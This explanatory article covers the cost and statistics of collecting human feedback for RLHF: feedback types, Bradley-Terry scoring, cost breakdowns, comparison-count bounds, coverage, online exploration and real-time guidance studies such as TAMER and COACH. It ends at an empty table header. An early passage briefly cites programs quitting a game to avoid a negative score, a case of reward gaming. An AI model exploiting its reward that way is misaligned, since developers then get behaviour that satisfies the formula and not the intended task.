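# The cost and scale of human feedback collection for training AI systems

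## Kinds of human feedback and what makes up their cost

Human feedback collection is the gathering of people's judgements about what an AI system does, for use in training that system. For example, a person marks the better of two chatbot answers or scores a game-playing program's moves, and the developer then adjusts the system to produce more of what people approved. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. Here, evaluators are the people who judge, whether they are paid workers, study participants or ordinary users, and a judgement is one recorded act of feedback. Every judgement takes somebody's time, and the developer usually pays for it.

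### Why developers train on judgements

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a formula the designer writes in advance. That works for chess, where the rules define a win. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a helpful answer or a well-kept kitchen, and a poor formula can be worse than none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that quit a game early because quitting avoided a negative score. Human judgement can stand in for the formula because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

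Kaufmann and colleagues consider it impractical in most cases for a person to give every reward directly, because the effort is large and the program would have to wait for the person at each step. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how an evaluator would score new behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked those outputs, and the developers used the rankings to train the reward model.

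The last step updated the policy, which is the part of a system that chooses actions or produces text. InstructGPT's policy answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This step saved money because it needed no human evaluators. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used at most 60,000 human judgements for the reward model but trained the policy on 2 million outputs.

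### Comparisons, scores, corrections and demonstrations

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses a household robot as a running example. Suppose the robot is learning to put away dishes.

- A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs or clips is better. The owner watches two recordings and picks the one in which no plate knocks against the shelf.
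- Scalar feedback is a number on a scale. The owner watches one recording and gives it 0.5, on a scale from minus 1 to 1.
- A correction changes what the system did. The owner moves a glass from the shelf the robot chose to the right one.
- A demonstration shows the task from the start. The owner puts the dishes away while the robot records.

A demonstration needs somebody who can do the task well, while a comparison needs only somebody who can recognise the better result. But a comparison conveys very little information, because it records only a choice between two results. A correction falls somewhere between the two. Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" only for changes made after the system has acted, and call a change made while it is still acting an "intervention". A correction gives the developer both the flawed and the corrected version, which can be treated as a comparison in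 which the corrected version was preferred.

Scalar feedback is quick to give and looks richer than a comparison, but the evaluator has to apply a consistent standard. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Ji and Chen (2025) found in *Pref-GUIDE* that people watching programs learn gave widely different scores to similar behaviour. They attribute this to people rewarding attempts at first and expecting results later. The thumbs-up button in a chatbot is a coarse form of scalar feedback. Many interfaces also combine scores with comparisons by asking how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a simple choice between answers before training the reward model.

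### How a choice becomes a number

A comparison records only which output won, while the policy update needs a score for each output. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every output a score r and sets the chance that an evaluator prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where exp(r) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power r. Say A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and the chance that A wins is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The other 27% covers slips and honest differences of taste. Only the gap between the scores matters: add 10 to both and the answer is still 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

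Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the evaluators' choices to find scores that would make those choices likely. For each judgement, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all the judgements. When two outputs are nearly equal in quality, the evaluator's choice is close to random, so a single judgement is weak evidence of which is better.

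### Four timings

The same kind of feedback can reach the system at very different times, and the timing determines who has to be present. For example, one task in *GUIDE*, a study of live feedback by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), requires a program to find a treasure in a maze.

In real-time guidance, an evaluator watches the program act and learn. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the evaluator hovered a mouse over a window to show approval or disapproval. The software added that value to the reward at each step, and the policy changed as the person watched. The evaluator gave feedback for ten minutes while a second model learned to imitate their scores. That model then gave the feedback for another ten minutes.

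With offline collection the developer records clips of the untrained program, sends pairs of clips to evaluators, and waits for all the answers before training the policy. Periodic collection repeats this in rounds: judge a large batch, retrain, record the improved program, judge again. Online collection shrinks the batches until the policy changes after each small one. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put figures on all three for a language model. Their online method updates after every 64 judgements. Their periodic method retrains after every 400 such batches, or 25,600 judgements, and each time it starts the reward model and the policy afresh and uses all the judgements so far. (A simulated evaluator, meaning a program that answers in place of a person, made the choices in their tests.)

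| Timing | Who must be present | When the policy updates | Can a judgement be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time guidance | An evaluator, watching throughout | Within seconds | Yes, if stored, but the evaluator's standard may have moved |
| Offline collection | Nobody during training | After all judgements are in | Yes |
| Periodic collection | Nobody live; evaluators return for each round | After each large batch | Yes, in every later round |
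| Online collection | Nobody live; evaluators must be on call during the training run | After each small batch | Yes, though old judgements concern an older policy |

Developers collect feedback in rounds because the policy changes during training. A reward model trained only on clips of a program bumping into walls has little basis for judging the program once it runs smoothly down corridors. Outputs from the current policy are called on-policy data, though Lambert observes that people who collect preferences use the term loosely for outputs from the current family of models, not strictly from its latest version. The benefit of online collection seems to depend on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the version with online collection 71% of the time. Offline collection did about as well when the task was to continue a story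 in a given style.

Online collection differs from real-time guidance, though Ji and Chen use "online" learning to mean that a person watches live. The system of Ziegler and colleagues was online because people judged fresh outputs and their answers counted during the same training run, but nobody watched live. Workers at the data company Scale AI answered requests from a queue that the software tried to keep at 1,000 or more. The run paused whenever answers fell behind schedule, and the reward model was due to be retrained only 19 times after its first training.

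Ziegler and colleagues collected feedback continuously during training, so by the time they spotted a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have gone into the reward model. They came to favour periodic collection, which leaves time to check a batch before using it.

Real-time feedback can also be reused after the session ends. Ji and Chen converted stored scores from 50 evaluators into comparisons. They assumed that a person's standard stays constant for about five seconds, which covered ten consecutive scores, and compared all 45 pairs of scores in each five-second window. They recorded a tie when two scores differed by less than 5% of the scale.

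### What makes up the bill

For feedback on recorded outputs, the labour cost is a simple product:

labour = items × judgements per item × minutes per judgement ÷ 60 × hourly price

and the total is

total = labour + training of evaluators + quality checks + management + discarded data

An item is whatever the evaluator judges at one time, such as a pair of answers. The hourly price is what the developer pays, which can be well above what the evaluator earns if the developer hires through a data company. The cost of real-time guidance breaks down the same way, except that the length of the session determines the minutes.

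*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) estimates the hours needed to collect five judgements of each of 1,000 paintings. Each rating took 27.3 seconds, so rating would need about 38 hours. Each comparison took 10.7 seconds, so comparing would need about 15 hours.

The first column of the table covers a hypothetical project to compare 10,000 pairs of short chatbot answers, using illustrative rates that come from no source. One person judges each pair, which takes two minutes at $30 an hour, so 10,000 judgements take 333 hours and cost $10,000 in labour. The example also assumes that one judgement in five is unusable, so the developer must buy 12,500 to keep 10,000. A second person redoes a tenth of all the judgements bought, 20 evaluators each get four paid hours of training, and a manager spends 80 hours at $50 an hour. The other columns change one thing at a time. In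 the second, three people judge each pair. In the third, the short answers are replaced with long ones that take ten minutes to compare, and in the fourth, experts paid $150 an hour compare those long answers.

| | Short answers | Short, three judgements each | Long answers | Long answers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable judgements | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours to make them | 333 | 1,000 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
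| Labour | $10,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Discarded data | $2,500 | $7,500 | $12,500 | $62,500 |
| Quality checks | $1,250 | $3,750 | $6,250 | $31,250 |
| Training | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Management | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $20,150 | $47,650 | $75,150 | $359,750 |

For short answers, labour is only half the bill, and a developer could save about as much by better organisation as by faster judging. For long answers it is two thirds, and checks and discards grow along with it because they too consist of people reading. With experts, everything that scales with reading time comes to about 96% of the total. (Management would in practice grow somewhat with the hours, which the table ignores.)

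The smaller terms can be larger than these guesses. For *MRMR* (2025), a test set of expert-level questions, annotating a question took ten minutes and validating it took four more, so checking added 40% to the time. Discarded labels can add even more to the cost. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid 41 crowdworkers to label uses of the word "they" and had to disregard 23 of them for inattention, so 100 labels cost $40.98 but 100 usable ones cost $93.33. That task had right answers, and careless workers are harder to spot when the labels are a matter of taste. Lambert expects some waste in any purchase of preference data, because the first weeks of a typical six-week contract go to calibration and the buyer discards more of the early batches than of the later ones.

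The average number of judgements per item can be a fraction. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their requests to five people each to measure how often evaluators agreed. This raised the average to 1.2 judgements per request and increased the labour by a fifth. They also reduced the amount of reading per output by showing four outputs for each prompt instead of two, since the evaluator reads the prompt only once.

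### Judgements, hours and money

The number of judgements, the hours people spend and the money a developer pays are different quantities, and reducing one may not reduce another. In the table, moving from short to long answers multiplies the hours by five without changing the number of judgements. Using experts instead of ordinary evaluators multiplies the labour cost by five without changing the hours.

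Counts are the least dependable of the three, because one piece of feedback can carry much more information than another. The real-time scores that Ji and Chen reused arrived at two per second, or about 1,200 in ten minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), evaluators needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers, which counts as a single piece of feedback.

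A single act of feedback can also produce many training examples. Ouyang and colleagues had evaluators rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the developers shuffled them in with the rest as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern. CH-Wang and colleagues found that evaluators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, so each comparison gave about 10.4 training pairs instead of one. The method produced better models, but the researchers warn against simply counting pairs, since some kinds may be more useful for training than others.

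Hours are easier to compare between studies, provided it is clear what people did in that time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgement alone took just under a minute, while judging and explaining the judgement aloud took about six. Hours of work also don't show how long collection takes in calendar time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) collected 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week with fewer than 20 annotators. At that pace, 10,000 judgements would take about a month.

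A developer with a fixed budget has to compare sources of feedback by cost, but research has often compared them in other ways. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) object that earlier studies compared equal numbers of human and machine-made judgements, although their prices are far apart. They compare equal spending on each instead. Their figure for human data, $1.30 a sample, covers only the annotators' labour. In the short-answer column above, labour is about half of what the developer pays.

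## What theory says about how many comparisons are needed

Statistical theory shows how the number of comparisons needed grows with the complexity of the reward, the error rate of the evaluators and the gaps in the data, but it rarely gives the number itself.

### The information in one comparison

A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, as Yao, He and Gastpar note in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. An evaluator who makes mistakes conveys less. If the evaluator picks the better output with probability p, the information in bits is

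I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an evaluator is right 84% of the time, each comparison carries 1 + 0.84 × log₂ 0.84 + 0.16 × log₂ 0.16 = 1 − 0.211 − 0.423, or about 0.37 bits. It therefore takes nearly three comparisons to convey one bit.

Two evaluators who are each right 84% of the time will agree about 73% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6% of comparisons, and both are wrong in 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6%. If they make the same mistakes, for example because a confident tone misleads both of them, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

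| Chance that the evaluator is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit, at least | Agreement rate of two independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 84% | 0.37 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 58% |
| 55% | 0.007 | 138 | 50.5% |

As two outputs get closer in quality, the information from comparing them falls much faster than the evaluator's accuracy. In the Bradley-Terry model, an evaluator picks the better output 84% of the time when the scores differ by 1.66, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. A comparison of the closer pair gives about a fiftieth as much information about which output is better.

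For some tasks, counting bits gives a minimum number of comparisons. Ranking 1,000 outputs from best to worst takes about 8,530 bits of information, enough to identify one order among all the possible ones. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so a perfect evaluator would need at least that many comparisons. An evaluator who is right 84% of the time on every pair would need at least 23,300.

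Evaluators can be close to 50% for two quite different reasons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the outputs are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model, a comparison of outputs A and B follows

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × true difference

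The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. The true difference is what the evaluator would conclude after thinking everything through, and the default is a habit such as favouring the longer answer. When attention is zero and there is no default, the choices are coin flips, and no number of them can show which output is better.

Xing also derives a lower limit on the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two outputs. With a 5% risk of error, the limit is 4 comparisons if attention times the true difference equals 1, and 324 if evaluators are a tenth as attentive. The limit grows with the inverse square of attention, at least when attention is low, so slower judging could reduce the total cost. If evaluators who spent twice as long on each pair were twice as attentive, a quarter as many judgements would be enough and the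 total hours would halve. But that is a large assumption, and Xing leaves the effect of evaluation time on attention to future experiments.

### Learning a reward from n comparisons

Few developers need a complete ranking of a fixed set of outputs. They need a reward model that works on new outputs, which is possible only if these have something in common with the ones evaluators judged. The standard analysis supposes that d numbers, called features, describe each output, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

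r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

The features could be simple properties such as length or politeness. In a language model they are usually the numbers in the last internal layer before the output, and learning the reward means finding the d weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the usual way of fitting the weights to n comparisons satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

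error ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

apart from a small correction for weights that the data leave undetermined. The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted score gap over the pairs that evaluators compared. C is a fixed constant and γ depends on the range of the scores. Leaving those aside, the error falls as the square root of d/n. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with twice as many features takes twice as many comparisons to learn equally well.

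The result depends on several assumptions, and real projects strain all of them.

- The features are known and fixed. The developer of a language model would have to freeze everything but the last layer, whereas InstructGPT's developers let the features change while they trained the reward model.
- The reward is a weighted sum of those features. This is reasonable if the pretrained model already represents what people care about, and wrong if, say, people like humour only in some combination of circumstances that no feature captures.
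- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. All evaluators share one set of true scores, and any departure from them is random error, independent from one comparison to the next.
- The scores have a known limit, which enters through γ.

The constant γ can matter more than d. If scores lie between −M and M, then γ = 1/(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)), which is 0.20 for M = 1 and 0.0066 for M = 5. Because the bound divides by γ², raising M from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 870. More comparisons are needed because when one output wins nearly every time, it is hard to tell from the results whether it is better by 4 points or by 8. Much of the increase comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions, since few real pairs lie at the extremes.

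Zhu and colleagues show that no method for choosing the best answer can improve on the square root of d/n by more than a constant factor in every case. Beating that rate requires extra structure in the problem. Yao and colleagues assume that only k of the d features affect people's choices, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The squared error then falls as k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. With 2,048 features of which 92 matter, this means about a seventh as many comparisons for the same error.

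They tested the idea on the language model Llama-3.2-1B, whose last internal layer has 2,048 features. They trained only the final weights and added a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, which raised accuracy by at least 3% over ordinary fitting. On one dataset, the reward model used about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200; on another, the share rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. Because the method found more useful features as the data grew, a developer could not treat k as a fixed property of human taste to look up and put into the formula.

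Zhu and colleagues prove that a reward model can be learned from rankings split into pairs, the method InstructGPT's developers used. In their bound, however, n is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine outputs counts once even though it yields 36 pairs. They also show that fitting each ranking as a whole uses the same data more efficiently when n is large.

### Coverage

All these guarantees concern pairs like those in the data. If evaluators compare short answers only with other short answers, and long answers only with long ones, even a million comparisons would not show whether people prefer short or long answers, because adding 10 to the score of every long answer would not change any prediction about those pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure how well the comparisons determine the score differences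 that will matter in use, which they call connectivity.

They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct answers. The margin in the table is the typical gap between the scores the reward model gave to two outputs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
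|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The same number of comparisons from different datasets gave accuracies eight points apart. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, while the test pairs cover general requests. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second in accuracy, so connectivity doesn't explain all of the difference. Pukdee and colleagues attribute SHP's second place to its smaller margins, because a small error can reverse the order of true scores that are close together.

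Coverage changes once the policy starts to train. For a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, the untrained policy might give A 99% of the time and B 1%. The developer draws 100 pairs of answers from it and sends them to evaluators. Most pairs contain A twice, so they provide no information about which answer is better. Only about 2% contain one of each (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), which means the batch has about two useful comparisons, with a 14% chance of having none.

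Suppose the reward model overrates B by one point because of this limited evidence. The mistake hardly matters for the old policy, because it inflates the average score by only 0.01. But training raises the probability of answers that score well. If the policy moves to giving B 90% of the time, the same mistake inflates the average by 0.9, and the old data contain almost nothing that could correct it. New judgements can correct it, because about 18 of every 100 pairs drawn from the new policy contain both answers, nine times as many as before.

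The usual measure of coverage is the largest ratio, over all outputs, between the new policy's probability of producing an output and its probability in the data. In the example it is 0.90/0.01, or 90. If the old policy never produced B, the ratio would be infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that some offline methods need this ratio to be bounded for every output, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can work with coverage only of policies close to the starting one, because it draws fresh outputs during training and can control how far the policy drifts. "Online" here refers to fresh outputs, which don't need fresh human judgements.

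When a developer can't collect more data, the safe course is to lower each answer's score according to how uncertain it is, an approach called pessimism. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the ordinary method, fitting the scores and choosing the highest, falls short of the best answer by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. An answer with little data behind it can get a high score by luck, and a policy trained to maximize scores will choose it. In the same case, the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover.

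### Deciding what to compare next

Online collection allows the opposite approach, optimism, which treats an uncertain answer as if its score were near the top of the plausible range. This leads the policy to try the answer, which is worth doing when evaluators are available to check it but risky otherwise. Either the answer turns out to be good, or evaluators reject it and its score comes down.

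Other methods use uncertainty more directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two answers whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons. This learns the whole reward function efficiently, but it may use judgements to rank two bad answers that no sensible policy would give. Posterior sampling keeps a range of reward functions that fit the data, draws one at random and acts as if it were true, so it occasionally tries answers whose quality is uncertain. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, combines posterior sampling with a model of evaluators' competence, and finds that the best results require new comparisons when the ideal policy is far from the starting one.

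Guarantees for online collection usually limit regret, which is the total amount by which the policies used over T rounds fall short of the best policy. Each round uses one comparison. If regret grows as the square root of T, the average shortfall per round shrinks as one over the square root of T, so once again halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out such a guarantee for an optimistic method called VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation). For a reward with d features, regret grows at most as

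exp(2R + R/β) × √(κdT)

up to logarithmic factors. R is the limit on the size of the reward, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and κ measures how far a baseline policy, explained below, differs from the starting one. The square-root part looks reassuring, but the exponential part is enormous for realistic settings. The best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, the exponential is about 4 × 10²², and no feasible number of comparisons would make the guarantee say anything useful.

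Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that for VPO this is not just the result of a loose proof. Comparisons only reveal differences between scores, so VPO measures every answer against a fixed baseline policy. It gives optimistic scores to answers whose advantage over the baseline is uncertain. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from the current policy, so the comparison shows how those answers rank against each other but not against the baseline.

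Their example has three answers, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0, and the baseline mostly gives the good one. The starting policy picks each answer a third of the time, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that the first comparison involves only bad answers. VPO then has no data on how they compare with the good answer, and its optimism gives them the highest scores it can. The policy almost stops producing the good answer, so evaluators keep comparing bad answers with each other, and their feedback doesn't correct the mistake. There is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for half of exp(R/β) rounds. That is about 11,000 comparisons if R is ten times β, and more than anyone could collect if R is fifty times β.

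Drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy would avoid this problem, but it fails when the reference is poor. According to Li and Yan, two other optimistic methods, XPO and SELM, amount to this. Two good answers will both beat a terrible one almost every time, so we can't tell from those wins which of the good answers is better. Li and Yan prove a milder loss here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1 in 64, but it too can last for exponentially many rounds.

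Their own scheme compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and also updates the baseline each round. Because the opponent improves during training, the comparisons stay informative. Regret then grows as T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), without exponential factors. For β = 0.02 the power is 0.505, slightly above the 0.5 of a square root. However, the proof covers a narrower setting, with a fixed list of answers and no prompts, and the bound contains the square of the number of answers. With β = 0 and 100 possible answers, that factor alone would require roughly 100 million comparisons before the average shortfall became small. A language model can give vastly more than 100 answers, and the bound does not account for what feedback on one answer reveals about similar ones.

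### Why the bounds don't give a count for a language model

As a rough illustration of the square root of d/n, suppose a developer wants a typical error of 0.1 in the predicted score gap, uses the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, sets the unknown constant C to 1 and ignores the logarithm of 1/δ.

| Further assumption | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Only 92 features matter, and γ is left out | about 28,500 |
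| All 2,048 features matter, and γ is left out | about 205,000 |
| All features matter, and scores lie between −1 and 1 | about 5.3 million |
| All features matter, and scores lie between −5 and 5 | about 4.6 billion |

The larger figures are numbers of comparisons at which a proof guarantees success in the worst case. They aren't requirements, since InstructGPT's developers managed with rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The smaller figures aren't predictions either, because nobody knows what d should be for a model whose features change during training. Counting every adjustable number would make d a billion or more, while counting only the directions that affect people's choices might leave a few dozen. Chen and colleagues, including Li and Yan, acknowledge that such guarantees rest on simple structures such as linear rewards and remain far from describing deep neural networks. The relationship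 between error and the number of comparisons is more useful than the totals. A developer who has measured the error at 10,000 comparisons can reasonably expect to need about 40,000 to halve it, provided that the features, the evaluators and the kind of output stay the same.

Disagreement between evaluators is a more fundamental problem, because the theory treats all of it as error. Suppose half the evaluators always prefer brief answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two styles equal scores. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise, but equal scores still don't match any evaluator's preferences.

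Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no single set of scores could reproduce. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted scores settled on the closest approximation that the Bradley-Terry model allows. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for data that followed the model.

Uneven attention can even put the wrong output first. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet with unlimited data the fitted scores still put B above A, because B's big win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

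Xing found signs of such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of one model beating the next would add up to zero around any loop, such as from model A to B to C and back to A. About 4.2% of the voting pattern violated this rule. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The excess fits the theory of limited attention, but mixing different prompts and voters could also have produced it.

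## Experiments with people guiding an agent in real time

People who watch an agent (a program that plays a game or controls a robot) learn react a moment late, compare the agent with what it did earlier, and may give less feedback as they get tired or satisfied. The guarantees in the last section therefore don't apply to them, because those guarantees assume that evaluators judge by one fixed set of scores and make independent errors. Researchers have studied these habits since the 2000s, mostly with simple games and a handful of people.

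### What approval means

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER, in which a person presses one key to approve of what the program just did and another to disapprove. In Tetris it works like this:

1. The program describes each place where the falling piece could go by a list of features.
2. A model predicts, as a weighted sum of those features, how much approval each placement would get.
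3. The program chooses the placement with the highest prediction.
4. If the evaluator reacts, the program compares the reaction with the prediction and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. If the evaluator does nothing, the weights stay the same, because the person may not be paying attention.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, since a good move may not lead to a reward until much later. TAMER uses only the human evaluator's immediate reaction. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive evaluator considers a move's consequences before judging it, so the reaction can serve as a direct label on the move.

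TAMER learned quickly but levelled off early. Nine people used it to train Tetris programs after two practice runs, and by the third game the programs cleared 65.89 lines on average. The best earlier method in the comparison had reached 5 lines at that stage, though its developers had discarded a version that reached about 42. But after 3,000 games, one program that learned without people cleared 586,103 lines. Most of the evaluators had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further.

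If people's approval depends only on the move they are judging, the same move should get the same reaction whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares, and rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk, it took the same passable route in every group.

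People gave the first step of that third walk an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. They praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = value of taking it − average value of what the program does now

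Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. While the program nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action is about 5 points better than its usual choice, so it has an advantage of +5 and deserves praise. Once the program nearly always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of −5 and deserves criticism. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, in proportion to the feedback. The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the program adopts it, so the evaluator can gradually stop praising it.

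In TAMER, a small reward can undo earlier training. Researchers used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was far below the large total the model had learned to predict for staying still, so the model lowered that prediction.

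With COACH, the same kind of robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and knew how the method would interpret each signal, so these times are close to a best case.

The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but not that it follows the advantage formula. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people whose dog had always been passable gave the lowest average score. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they prove converges under all three.

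### Learning from screen images

TAMER's Tetris program worked from a short list of features that the researchers had chosen. A program that learns from the screen receives much more input. Two successive images of a bowling game, at 160 by 160 pixels each, contain 51,200 numbers. A person gives about 1,000 reactions in 15 minutes, which is very little data for training a large neural network.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, got around this in two ways. They first trained a network, without using any human time, to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. They also stored and reused every reaction, so the program made about ten updates from stored feedback for every four from new feedback.

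Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. On average, the programs overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and an expert player's after 15. Six of the trainers ended up with a program that played better than they did. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their programs learned nothing useful.

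Warnell and colleagues tested only one game and hardly varied the settings because human feedback was hard to obtain. Each new setting needed another group of people, whereas a researcher tuning a method on a simulator can run it hundreds of times overnight.

### Reaction delay

When a program acts several times a second, it has to work out which action a person's reaction refers to. In Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program acts about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER divides the credit for a reaction among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have prompted it. For this task, Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the key press covers 0.15 of that 0.4-second range, so it gets 37.5% of the credit.

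The right delay to assume between an action and the feedback on it depends on what people are waiting to see. In the bowling game, evaluators tended to wait until the pins fell, so they reacted two to four seconds after the throw or spin responsible. Warnell and colleagues got better results by spreading credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 4 seconds before each reaction than by giving nearly 90% of it to the final second. The COACH robot used a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which adapts COACH to neural networks, found that its own task and evaluators required just over a second.

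GUIDE, the mouse-hovering method described in the first section, handles delay more simply. It shifts the continuous stream of scores from the mouse back by a fixed amount, two seconds for bowling and one second for the other games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values by trying the system themselves. Using a fixed delay saves a lot of tuning, but people's reaction times differ. In the fastest of the three games, people with quicker reflexes tended to train better programs. The researchers suggest this is because their scores lined up better with the actions they were judging.

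| Method | Task | People | Guidance per person | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
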